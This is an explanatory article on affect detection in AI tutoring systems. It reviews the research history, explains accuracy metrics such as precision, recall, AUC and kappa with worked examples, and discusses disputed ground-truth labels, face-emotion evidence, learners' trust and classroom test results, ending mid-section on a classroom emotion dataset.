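# When AI tutors misread emotion and attention: the accuracy of affect detection and its effect on learners' trust

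## How an AI tutor reads emotion and attention, and what it means to trust it

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one learner at a time by setting problems, checking answers and giving hints or explanations. Most tutors adapt only to what the learner types or clicks. Some also estimate how the learner feels, or whether the learner is paying attention, and adjust their teaching to suit. Researchers call this affect detection. The detector is the trained model that makes the estimate from signals such as the learner's face, direction of gaze or actions in the software. Detectors make mistakes, so a tutor can teach algebra correctly and still offer comfort to a learner who was content.

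Work on detecting learners' emotions began well before chatbots. *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2010) traces the surge of interest to Rosalind Picard's 1997 book *Affective Computing*. In the early 2000s Cristina Conati built a system that tracked joy and distress in players of an educational game, and other groups tried posture, voice and mouse movements. The best-known system of the period is AutoTutor, which teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. *AutoTutor detects and responds to learners affective and cognitive states* (D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) described a version that detected boredom, engagement, confusion and frustration from the dialogue, the body and the face. *Emotional Learning Analytics* (D'Mello and Jensen) reports a trial of this approach with 84 learners. The emotion-sensitive tutor helped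 students who knew little of the subject, though only in the second of two half-hour sessions, and it did less for students who already knew a good deal. Later projects were larger, and one trained detectors on the activity records of 69,174 students using an online algebra platform in their ordinary classes. The newest tutors run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *MathBuddy* (2025) presents a mathematics tutor of this kind, which adapts its replies to the student's emotional state, and *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) adds the learner's facial expression to the model's instructions.

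### The states worth detecting

Much of the psychology of emotion deals with six basic emotions: fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise. These fit a tutoring session badly, since, as Baker and colleagues point out, a student is unlikely to feel sad or afraid for long during an hour of exercises. *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments* (McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier study in which seven college students named their feelings aloud while AutoTutor taught them. In 91% of their 215 remarks, they named boredom, confusion, curiosity, frustration or a moment of sudden insight. In the other 9%, they named basic emotions such as anger or disgust. The sample was tiny, but later researchers have kept to much the same list, and the learning-related emotions they study most are confusion, frustration, boredom, delight and engaged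 concentration (intense and complete attention to the task).

A teacher would want to know about these states because they call for different responses. Confusion arises when new information clashes with what the learner already knows, and frustration when something blocks the learner from a goal. *The Confrustion Constellation* (Baker, Cloude and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which brief spells of both were associated with better learning and long spells with worse, so a teacher who steps in at the first puzzled look may interrupt a useful struggle. Boredom is more worrying. A 2010 study by Baker and colleagues, which covered three quite different learning programs and students in the Philippines and the United States, found that boredom tended to persist once it had set in. It was also associated with poorer learning and with "gaming the system", where students exploit quirks of the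 software to get answers without learning the material. These are correlations, and students may well be bored because they are learning nothing. Still, the pattern gives a tutor some reason to respond quickly to boredom and more patiently to confusion.

An AI tutor may also try to detect attention. Researchers speak of engagement, meaning involvement in learning, and usually divide it into behavioural, cognitive and emotional parts. A student can look engaged, with their eyes on the screen, and still be mind wandering, which is a shift of attention from the task to unrelated thoughts.

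### From a frown to a hint

Suppose a student solving 3(x − 2) = 12 writes 3x − 2 = 12, looks at the line and frowns. Her laptop's camera records a few seconds of video, and software finds her face in each frame. The software then reduces the image to features, which are numbers a detector can use. For faces, these are often action units, coded movements of particular facial muscles. Her frown produces a high value for the unit that lowers the brows and perhaps a smaller value for the one that tightens the eyelids.

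The detector takes these numbers and returns a probability, say 0.7, that she is confused. It learned to do this from clips that people had labelled by hand. Researchers treat such labels as the ground truth, the correct answers for training and scoring, although people often disagree about them. There is some evidence for linking her frown to confusion. McDaniel and colleagues filmed 28 undergraduates working with AutoTutor and found that lowered brows and tightened lids were associated with confusion. Two people coded the muscle movements independently, and the correlation between a lowered brow and confusion was 0.46 for one coder and 0.42 for the other. The association is real, but lowered brows and confusion often occurred without each other.

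The tutor's designer sets a probability threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the tutor acts whenever its estimate exceeds it. In this case it offers a hint that the 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket. Researchers call the tutor's response the intervention. Whether or not the student corrects her line, the tutor uses her next expression and answer to make its next estimate. An intervention need not concern the mathematics. D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, in *I Feel Your Pain*, describe how the emotion-sensitive AutoTutor responded to confusion by attributing the difficulty to the material and encouraging the learner to keep going, with a matching expression on its animated face.

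The three main sources of evidence are the face, gaze and the log of the learner's actions. GazeTutor, a biology tutor that D'Mello and colleagues also describe, used a commercial eye tracker to detect when learners had stopped attending. It then told them to look at the tutor or at an important picture, and repeated what they had apparently missed. The action log needs no camera. In the example, it would show a wrong line followed by a long pause. D'Mello and Jensen describe detectors that use such logs in ASSISTments, a mathematics tutor for middle and high schools. Trained observers watched 229 students in school computer labs and noted their apparent states, and the researchers trained models to predict those notes from answers, hint requests and response times. Many systems combine sources, since a long pause could mean that the learner is thinking hard or has walked away, and a camera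 may be able to show which.

### How a reading can be wrong

People lower their brows for many reasons. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, a review of what the muscles of the upper face express, lists anger, concentration, scepticism, pain and physical effort alongside confusion. If the student with the equation was frowning in concentration and about to spot her own mistake, the detector has produced a false alarm, which means it reported a state she was not in. The hint then interrupts work that was going well.

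A miss is the reverse error, in which the detector fails to report a state the learner is in. Boredom is easy to miss because a bored face may show very little. McDaniel and colleagues could not easily tell bored learners from neutral ones by their facial movements, and their statistical model detected frustration no better than chance. The only movement that both coders linked to frustration was a pull at the corners of the mouth, possibly a half smile that students used to hide their annoyance. A detector that mistakes frustration for confusion misses the frustration and also raises a false alarm for confusion.

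Neither term covers the case where the tutor detects an emotion correctly but responds to the wrong cause. Suppose workmen are drilling in the corridor and the noise frustrates a student. The detector correctly reports frustration, but the tutor responds as if the algebra were the cause and gives her an easier equation, which does nothing about the noise and may insult her. Darwin had noticed this ambiguity by 1872. D'Mello and Graesser's chapter *Confusion* opens with his observation that a thinker's brow stays smooth until an obstacle in reasoning or an interruption brings on a frown.

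D'Mello and colleagues describe how a tutor can do harm by guessing wrongly why a student is bored. Students may be bored because they see no value in the work, or because it is far too hard or far too easy for them. A message about the usefulness of mathematics might help a student who sees no point in it, but it does not help one who finds it too hard. The researchers cite an experiment in which telling students with low competence how relevant mathematics was to their lives made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening. The usual scores for detectors miss this kind of failure because they measure only whether the detector named the right state.

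### Measuring how often a detector is right

In an invented test, 20 of 100 short video clips show a confused learner. The detector flags confusion in 30 clips and is right about 15 of them. These numbers determine the rest of the table.

| | Detector reports confusion | Detector reports no confusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner is confused | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Learner is not confused | 15 (false alarms) | 65 | 80 |
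| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all clips that the detector gets right. Here it is 15 + 65 = 80 out of 100, or 80%. A detector that never reported confusion would also score 80%, because 80 of the clips show none, but it would be useless because it would miss all 20 clips that do.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of real episodes that the detector catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Low precision means learners get hints and sympathy they didn't need, while low recall means they get no response when they would have welcomed help. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.60 in this example. It is low if either precision or recall is low. The detector that never reports confusion has a recall of zero, and researchers conventionally give it an F1 of zero.

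All these figures depend on the threshold. If the designer raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, the tutor will usually raise fewer false alarms but miss more confused learners. AUC (area under the curve) measures the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen clip of a confused learner a higher probability of confusion than a randomly chosen clip of a learner who is not confused. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. According to D'Mello and Jensen, the ASSISTments detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.68 for the four emotional states on a closely related measure, so they put roughly one pair in three in the wrong order. The researchers tested the detectors on students whose data was not used in training, which is called a person-independent test.

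A detector with a good AUC can still have poor precision when the state it detects is rare. A state's base rate is how often it actually occurs. Suppose the invented detector moves to a class where learners are confused in only 5% of clips, and it keeps the same recall and is just as likely to flag a learner who isn't confused. In 400 clips, it will catch 15 of the 20 confused learners and raise about 71 false alarms among the other 380. Precision drops from 50% to about 17%, which means about five in six alarms are wrong.

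Some researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for the agreement expected by chance and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The invented detector has a kappa of about 0.47. McDaniel and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 49%, but their model had to choose among five states and the base rate was 21%, so its kappa was 0.35. Comparing only the accuracies, 80% and 49%, makes the gap between the two detectors look larger than it is.

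### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories, so applying it to tutoring requires some care. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a learner, this means believing that the tutor is competent and well-meaning enough to depend on. Reliance is behaviour, such as using a hint or coming back the next day.

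People can rely on a tool they hardly trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who doubted the competence of AI systems but still relied on them heavily, because the systems were always available and nobody would judge their questions. The same students trusted their human teaching assistants but avoided asking them. The study is very small and did not examine emotion detection, but it is enough reason not to treat regular use of a tutor as proof of trust.

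Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trusting a system more than its reliability warrants overtrust, and trusting it less distrust. Their examples include a cruise ship's crew who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) predicts that novices will rely too much on AI tutors and experts too little. This is plausible but not established for tutoring, because the prediction rests mainly on earlier research on automation and the paper's own data are YouTube comments.

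People seem to need feedback to learn how far to trust an adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that had been either always right or always wrong in earlier rounds. When participants saw the correct answer after each round, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, a good record gave the adviser no advantage (38% for the reliable adviser and 48% for the unreliable one). The advice was about physics, probability and logic, and the advisers did not read emotions. A student can check an algebra hint by putting x = 6 back into the equation. She can check a remark about her state of mind only against her own sense of how she feels, and D'Mello and colleagues note that people understand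 their own emotional states rather poorly.

This is why it helps to separate trust in the tutor's subject knowledge from trust in its reading of the learner. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows the abilities of particular parts of a system. A student with highly specific trust could accept the hint about the bracket and dismiss the claim that she is confused. With low specificity, she trusts the tutor as a whole, so she could believe its poor readings of her mood because its algebra is good, or doubt its algebra because of a silly remark about her mood. For the invented detector in the table, where half the alarms are false, calibrated trust would mean treating "you look confused" as about as likely to be wrong as right, however good the hint that comes with it.

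## What counts as a correct reading

The invented test of 100 video clips depended on knowing which 20 showed a confused learner. In a real test, nobody knows this for certain. Researchers have to rely on people's judgments, which often disagree.

No bodily measurement is reliable enough to settle whether a reading of emotion is correct. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the search for one and found that no measure of the body or brain, alone or in combination, reliably identifies a particular emotion. When people are angry, for instance, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) may rise, fall or stay the same. The search is also partly circular, because to find the bodily signature of anger, a researcher must first decide which participants were angry, usually by asking them or by assuming that some event made them angry.

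All ground truth in this field therefore comes from human judges, and *Says Who?* (Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, 2024) describes what can go wrong with each kind. Learners can report feelings that nobody else can see, but they may not recognise a feeling or may not want to admit to it, and there is some evidence that asking people how they feel changes how they feel. Trained classroom observers apply the same definitions to everyone and can take the situation into account, but they see only what learners show. Labelling a recording afterwards does not disturb the lesson, but in one project students disliked labelling videos of themselves so much that the researchers abandoned the procedure. Mind wandering may have no visible signs, so researchers usually interrupt learners to ask whether their minds have wandered.

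### Measuring agreement between two judges

Suppose a learner and an observer each go through 100 clips of the learner's lesson and mark the ones in which she was bored.

| | Observer marks bored | Observer marks not bored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner marks bored | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Learner marks not bored | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 62 = 74 clips. That sounds respectable, but they would have agreed on many clips even if each had scattered the same number of marks at random. Both would then have marked "bored" on 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of clips and "not bored" on 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%, which makes 62% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two judges used:

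κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

The two judges' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they agreed less often than chance would predict, kappa would be negative. There is no single threshold for good enough agreement, but people training in the classroom observation method that Zambrano and colleagues used must reach a kappa above 0.6 with their trainer before they qualify.

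### Four judges of the same lesson

The classic comparison comes from *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor* (Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues, 2006), in which 28 undergraduates studied computer literacy with the tutor for 32 minutes. Straight afterwards, each student watched a video of their own face next to a recording of the screen. The video stopped every 20 seconds, and the student marked which of seven states had been present: boredom, confusion, flow (absorbed interest), frustration, delight, surprise or neutral. Students could also mark a state they noticed between stops. A week later, each student did the same for another student's session. Two research assistants, trained in coding facial movements and in the workings of tutorial dialogue, judged every session separately.

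| Pair of judges | Kappa, all judgements | Kappa, 20-second stops | Kappa, moments marked between stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and trained judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Learner and trained judge 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Peer and trained judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Peer and trained judge 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Trained judges 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

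Peers were barely better than chance at naming what the learner reported. The trained judges did better, and Graesser and colleagues conclude that expertise helps, but it improved the judges' agreement with each other far more than their agreement with the learner. A detector trained on their labels would learn to reproduce fairly consistent expert opinions that only loosely matched the student's own account.

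Agreement is higher in the last column, but that column covers only 78 to 180 judgements per pair, compared with about 2,500 at the fixed stops, and the judges chose the moments themselves. Confusion accounted for 38% of the labels at those moments, and delight and frustration for 19% each. At the fixed stops, the most common label was neutral (37%), while delight, frustration and surprise together made up 6.5%. People agree better about vivid episodes, but most of what a tutor monitors over a whole lesson is less vivid.

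Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard (2009), in *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, tested how well people label facial expressions without context. They took ten of these sessions and cut out eight-second clips around points where the two trained judges had agreed completely. Three new coders labelled the clips in random order, without seeing the rest of the lesson. They matched the trained judges' labels in only 38%, 50% and 39% of cases (kappas of 0.25, 0.38 and 0.28). Agreement was above 80% for delight and lowest for frustration and confusion, two of the states a tutor most needs to tell apart.

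The new coders did better than chance, although Hoque and colleagues describe this result as below chance. They put chance at 51% because a few labels dominated the set, but the new coders did not use the labels in those proportions. The kappas Hoque and colleagues report are positive and imply a chance level of roughly 15% to 19%. The coders still did badly on clips that two experts had found clear, and developers usually train detectors on short clips much like these. Part of the difficulty was that the pull at the corners of the mouth that McDaniel and colleagues had linked to frustration was also the best sign of delight.

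### What pupils report and what observers see

Graesser and colleagues left open whether the learner or the expert should be the gold standard, and suggested that a score combining both might be easiest to defend. Nearly two decades later, Zambrano and colleagues built detectors from learners' labels and from experts' labels and compared them. They studied 124 middle-school pupils in the south-eastern United States who spent two science lessons playing Crystal Island, a game about investigating a disease outbreak. A character in the game occasionally sent each pupil a text message asking how they felt, while two certified observers went round the room noting each pupil's apparent state. The detectors used the log of pupils' actions in the game, not their faces.

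The two sets of labels differed widely. The observers recorded engaged concentration more than 80% of the time and boredom around 5%, while the pupils said they were focused in 29% of their answers and bored in 32%. Timing explains some of the difference, because the game mostly sent its question when a pupil reached a milestone, whereas the observers worked through the class in a fixed order. But earlier studies also found that pupils reported much more boredom than observers saw.

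Detectors trained on pupils' reports and those trained on observations did about equally well when each set was scored against its own kind of label. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 for the first set and from 0.67 to 0.80 for the second. Zambrano and colleagues then ran both sets on the same 15,964 20-second stretches of play. The two detectors for happiness or delight correlated at 0.24, those for focus at 0.20, those for frustration at 0.16, those for boredom at 0.09 and those for confusion at 0.01. The pupil-trained boredom detector correlated more strongly with the observer-trained detector for confusion (0.17) than with the one for boredom. A developer with only one set of labels would have seen a respectable AUC but no sign of this disagreement.

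Both sets of labels were related to things that matter in school, which suggests that neither is mostly noise. Pupils with more boredom according to the pupil-trained detector had less confidence in their ability at science (a correlation of −0.29) and less interest in the activity (−0.31). More boredom according to the observer-trained detector also went with less interest (−0.27), and with smaller learning gains (−0.39). Zambrano and colleagues argue that both labels can be right at once, because a pupil who finds microbiology dull may still work at it steadily, and so feel bored but look engaged. Their evidence comes from one game in one school, and they did not build detectors from recordings labelled afterwards, as the AutoTutor studies did. They note that an observer in the room can see that a pupil is upset about a quarrel with a friend and leave that moment out, which is harder to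 do from a video.

### Does a face show a feeling?

A camera-based detector also relies on the assumption that people who feel the same way move their faces in the same way. Barrett and colleagues examined this assumption for the six basic emotions, in a review that the Association for Psychological Science describes as covering more than 1,000 published findings. They asked how often people show the expected expression when they feel the emotion, which is close to recall, and how often they show it when they don't, which would be a false alarm.

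A meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found an average correlation of 0.31 between the expected facial movements and a measure of the emotion. In studies that counted occurrences, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35% for any single emotion. Most studies never counted how often the expression appeared without the emotion, and without that figure nobody can work out how likely it is that a scowling person is angry. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the kind of smile that psychologists have long taken as the mark of real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with other people.

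Actors do not follow the standard expressions closely either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions.

Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the person and the situation, so software that infers an emotion directly from a frown goes beyond the evidence. They extend this claim to other emotions, although they acknowledge that there is far less research on those. Confusion and boredom, for example, have been studied much less than anger.

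Few of their opponents defend a fixed code linking expressions to emotions. Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner and Cordaro, who work in the tradition of basic emotions, denying any "one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and experience. The two sides disagree about how regular the link is and whether it is regular enough to be useful. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a study of 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* (2020) accepts that the link between face and feeling is moderate at best, but argues that spontaneous reactions in a specific applied setting may be more informative than reactions to abstract laboratory tasks.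 This argument is reasonable for tutoring, because the range of likely states is small and the software knows what the learner is working on. But a real pattern across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to what one student is feeling at a given moment.

*Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* (2022) reviews work on a tutor that coaches students in managing their own learning. Face-reading software and students' reports agreed 75.6% of the time once the researchers had grouped similar emotions, such as anger and frustration. Agreement was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they are hard to compare with the AutoTutor kappas, and the broad groups made agreement easier. Even so, they suggest that software can detect some emotions reasonably well but is almost useless for others.

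### Smiles in an online language class

Hu and Gao (2025), in *Facial expression recognition reveals students' engagement in online class*, tested the narrower claim with adults learning Chinese by video call. Software scored each student's face for happiness every ten seconds during a 35-minute lesson, and the students filled in questionnaires afterwards. Among the 54 students in this part of the analysis, those with higher average happiness scores reported more positive emotional engagement (rank correlation ρ = 0.31). The scores did not correlate significantly with behavioural engagement, cognitive engagement or flow.

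Even the positive result holds only for the questions about positive feelings. The correlation with the whole emotional-engagement scale was 0.15 and not significant. With 54 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant, so the study could have missed weak links with the other kinds of engagement, though the correlation with flow was just 0.01. The sample was also selective, because Hu and Gao had to drop 42 of their 102 recruits for keeping their cameras off too much.

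A tutor needs to know how a learner feels at a given moment, and the link was much weaker on that timescale. Students watched a recording of the lesson and rated their feelings for every two minutes. Happiness scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the pleasure students reported, but 0.31 with visible behaviour such as asking and answering questions or taking notes. One explanation is that students smiled when they spoke to the teacher, much as the judo winners smiled at other people. If so, a smile detector would pick up participation in a live class, but there might be much less for it to detect when a student works alone with a program.

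### What disputed labels do to a score

Disagreement between judges limits what any detector can achieve. In the invented table, the learner and the observer agreed on 74 clips. On the other 26, a detector must contradict one of them, so its average accuracy against the two cannot exceed 74 + 13 = 87%. Developers can raise the score by discarding disputed clips, but a tutor in use still has to deal with the learner's ambiguous moments. *The Automatic Detection of Cognition Using EEG and Facial Expressions* (El Kerdawy, El Halaby and colleagues, 2020) mentions an engagement detector whose accuracy rose from 51% to 76% when disputed clips were discarded.

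The choice of judge can matter even more than the amount of noise. A detector that matched the observer in the table on every clip would have perfect precision and recall in a published test that used the observer's labels. Judged by the learner's own account, 12 of its 20 alarms would be right (60% precision), and it would catch 12 of her 30 bored moments (40% recall). A detector that matched the learner every time would have only 40% precision and 60% recall when tested against the observer's labels, and its developers might well abandon it.

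Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, distinguish between how accurately people judge someone's inner feeling from a face and how they respond to the look of the face, whatever the person feels. Observers' labels may measure only the second. That might be good enough, or even preferable, for deciding when to offer help, since the boredom that went with poor learning in Crystal Island was boredom as observers saw it.

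Trust, however, depends on whether the tutor seems competent to the learner, who never sees the observers' labels. If the tutor tells her she is bored and she thinks she was concentrating, she will count that as a mistake, even if two trained judges would have agreed with the tutor. This is an inference, because none of these labelling studies measured trust. But the AutoTutor kappas between learners and trained judges, 0.14 and 0.16, suggest that such disagreements could be common, and a developer who tests a detector only against observers will not find out how common they are.

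## Detecting emotion from faces, in the laboratory and in the classroom

Published scores for estimating emotion from video of faces range from barely better than guessing to above 99%. Much of this spread comes from which faces researchers chose and how they tested the systems, so readers need to know both to interpret a score.

### From video to estimate

Suppose the student who frowned at 3(x − 2) = 12 is working in a school computer room. The software first has to find her face. It searches each frame, draws a box round anything that resembles a face and gives the box a confidence score. The designer sets the minimum score for keeping a box. If the student puts a hand over her mouth or turns to a neighbour, there may be no box that meets the minimum. If a friend leans in to look at her screen, the tutor may attribute the friend's grin to her.

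Tracking individual students is harder still when they move around. Ashwin and Biswas (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis*, filmed children walking around and acting out scientific processes. Their program predicted where each child would be in the next frame and matched the nearest face to that position. It picked the right child 91% of the time. The researchers corrected the rest by hand, which would not help a tutor that has to respond during the lesson.

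The software next aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the mouth, then rotates and scales the image so that it can compare one frame with the next. Poor light or a steep camera angle can make the software misplace the landmarks, and any measurement that depends on them will also be wrong.

The software can then measure the expression. Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, used a commercial program that estimated how likely each of 19 action units was to be present in each frame. For each action unit, such as a lowered brow, they reduced the estimates from a few seconds of video (six seconds is about 75 frames) to three numbers: the maximum, the median and the amount of variation. Many newer systems skip action units and let a neural network learn its own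 features from labelled images, which makes it harder to work out why the system gave a particular answer.

Talking complicates this stage because it moves the lips and jaw. Resting faces complicate it too, because some people's eyebrows look raised even when they feel no particular emotion. Bosch and colleagues cite earlier work in which software and human coders agreed reasonably well about action units, but only after the researchers had corrected for these individual differences.

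The system then classifies the learner's emotional or mental state. Some systems have a separate yes-or-no detector for each state, while others choose one label from a fixed list. A single bad measurement can change the result. When the software in Ashwin and Biswas's study missed a lowered brow, it was more likely to label a confused child as sad. A system whose list contains only basic emotions cannot report confusion, however accurately it measures the face.

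Finally, many systems smooth their estimates over time, because a yawn or a badly lit frame can look like an emotion. Nguyen Nam, Dao Trong and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition*, describe a system for whole classes that uses this rule:

new smoothed score = 0.7 × old smoothed score + 0.3 × latest score

If the latest score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score is 0.30 after one step, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. With one-minute steps, the system takes two minutes to register half the change. In Nguyen Nam and colleagues' tests, smoothing raised the F1 score from 0.74 to 0.86 and removed 67% of the false changes of state. A teacher who wants a general impression of the class can accept the delay, but a tutor meant to catch a moment of confusion might offer its hint after the student has solved the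 problem. Smoothing also does not correct a lasting error, such as a shadow that makes a student look cross for the whole lesson.

### Posed expressions and real ones

Emotion detection systems score highest on posed expressions. In *A Real-Time Deep Learning Framework for Classroom Facial Expression Recognition*, Nand, Shaikh Ali and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a model on CK+, a standard collection of mostly posed expressions recorded in a laboratory. They report an accuracy of 99.34% on the training images, but the best accuracy on images held back for validation was 91.10%. They kept the proportion of each emotion the same in both sets, but they don't describe keeping each volunteer's images in a single set, so some of the same faces may have appeared in both. Despite the paper's title, they used no classroom recordings, which they recommend for future work.

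Even a score of 91% is weak evidence of how well the model would work in tutoring, because the seven categories were anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and did not include confusion, boredom or frustration. Posing also makes the task easier, because a volunteer who is asked to look angry tries to make the expression clear.

Real expressions can differ from posed ones in kind as well as strength. Bosch and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which people who were acting frustrated smiled in 10% of cases, while people who were really frustrated smiled in 90%. A detector trained on the actors would wrongly treat a smile in the classroom as evidence against frustration. Measuring action units, which comes before classifying emotion, can also be less accurate on spontaneous faces. One widely used research program was right 79.9% of the time on spontaneous faces,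 compared with 90.1% on posed ones.

Off-the-shelf models do badly with the subtle expressions of people at work. Anindho, Venkatesha and Blanchard (2026), in *Evaluating Web-trained Facial Expression Recognition in Collaborative Problem-Solving*, recorded 27 students solving a problem in groups of three. The students then watched their own videos and reported when they had been confused, curious, frustrated, disengaged and so on. The researchers ran several facial expression models, most trained on pictures from the web, on roughly 500,000 frames. Whatever the students had reported, the models most often labelled their faces "neutral". That label may often have described the faces fairly, but a tutor that relied on it would miss most of what the students said they felt.

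### Two days in a school computer lab

The most informative test in a real school is still the one by Bosch and colleagues, although its software is old. At a public school in the south-eastern United States, 137 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, played Physics Playground. In this game, the player draws ramps, levers and pendulums to steer a ball to a balloon. Each computer had a $30 webcam. Pupils fidgeted, chatted, left the room and sometimes crowded round one screen, and the researchers kept all of this in the data whenever the software could find a face.

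Trained observers supplied the labels by the same method as in Crystal Island, judging speech, posture and on-screen activity as well as the face. Over two days they made 1,767 usable observations of emotion. The researchers trained a separate detector for each state on two thirds of the pupils and tested it on the remaining third, which made the test person-independent. They repeated this 150 times with different random divisions of the pupils.

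The next table gives the results. The precision figures are calculated from the base rates, hits and false alarms that Bosch and colleagues report.

| State | Base rate | AUC | Recall | False alarms among other cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 4.1% | 0.61 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Confusion | 2.7% | 0.65 | 42% | 25% | 4% |
| Delight | 2.9% | 0.87 | 69% | 17% | 11% |
| Engaged concentration | 74.7% | 0.68 | 66% | 39% | 83% |
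| Frustration | 14.3% | 0.63 | 59% | 37% | 21% |

All five detectors beat chance. Delight was by far the easiest to detect, probably because delighted pupils smiled and bounced around a lot. But the precision column would worry anyone building a tutor on these detectors. In 1,000 observations, about 41 would be of a bored pupil. The boredom detector would catch 24 of these and wrongly flag 346 others. Its flags would be right 6% of the time, compared with 4% for picking pupils at random, so it adds little.

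Some of the false alarms occurred because the researchers had added artificial examples of rare states to the training data so that the detectors would report those states more often. The software was also at a disadvantage because the labels came from observers in the room, who could pick up things that a camera pointed at the face could not.

The detectors did not always rely on the expected signs. Boredom was associated with moving about, changing distance from the screen and turning the head, perhaps to look at other pupils' computers. Confusion was associated with raised eyebrows that kept changing, which Bosch and colleagues suggest may reflect surprise. The lowered brow that McDaniel and colleagues linked to confusion in AutoTutor was not among the ten features that the confusion detector used most. Confusion may show as a frown at a line of algebra but as a raised eyebrow at a ball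 rolling the wrong way, so a detector built for one program can't be assumed to work in another.

The noisy classroom explains only part of the modest scores. Bosch and colleagues cite a laboratory study of natural expressions that detected engagement with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 in their classroom. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined engagement differently. Nand and colleagues report AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on the posed expressions in CK+. Moving from posed to natural expressions therefore seems to lower scores more than moving from the laboratory to the school. Changes from one day to the next made little difference. Detectors trained on one day and tested on the other had an average AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.64 when trained and tested on the same day.

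### When the camera loses the face

In the classroom, the software also failed to track the face well enough to measure it in about a third of cases, because of poor light, hands over the face, fast movement or a turned head. The researchers left these cases out, so the scores in the table cover only the cases where tracking worked. A tutor in actual use has to do something even when it cannot track the pupil's face.

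Bosch, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, had already tried to fill the gap with the game's activity log, which recorded things like the number of objects a pupil drew and the time before a restart. The log was available in 94% of cases, compared with 65% for the face, but it detected emotion less accurately. In cases that had both signals, the face detectors had an average AUC of 0.67 and the log detectors 0.57.

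The researchers trained one detector on each signal and a further model to combine their predictions. When a signal was missing, they entered a probability of 0.5 for it to represent complete uncertainty. The combined system could make a prediction in 98% of cases, and its average AUC was 0.64, only slightly below that of the face alone. It scored 0.69 when the face was visible, but in the roughly one third of cases where only the log was available, it scored 0.58, which is not much better than guessing.

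The missing faces are unlikely to be a random sample. For delight, the software lacked usable face data 49% of the time. Bosch and colleagues attributed this to the short, three-second stretch of video that worked best for detecting delight. But movement was one of the clearest signs of delight, and fast movement sometimes made the software lose the face, so pupils jumping about with pleasure may have been among the hardest to track. Confusion was the exception to the general pattern, as the log detected it slightly better than the face did (0.60 against 0.57). That makes sense in a game where a confused player keeps restarting the level.

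### Including the phone on the desk

A newer approach analyses more than the face. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (Zhao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAER, a collection of 2,649 short clips of 136 university students in classrooms, libraries, laboratories and dormitories. About ten people labelled each clip, half choosing between "engaged" and "distracted" and the other half choosing among enjoyment, neutrality, confusion, fatigue and distraction.

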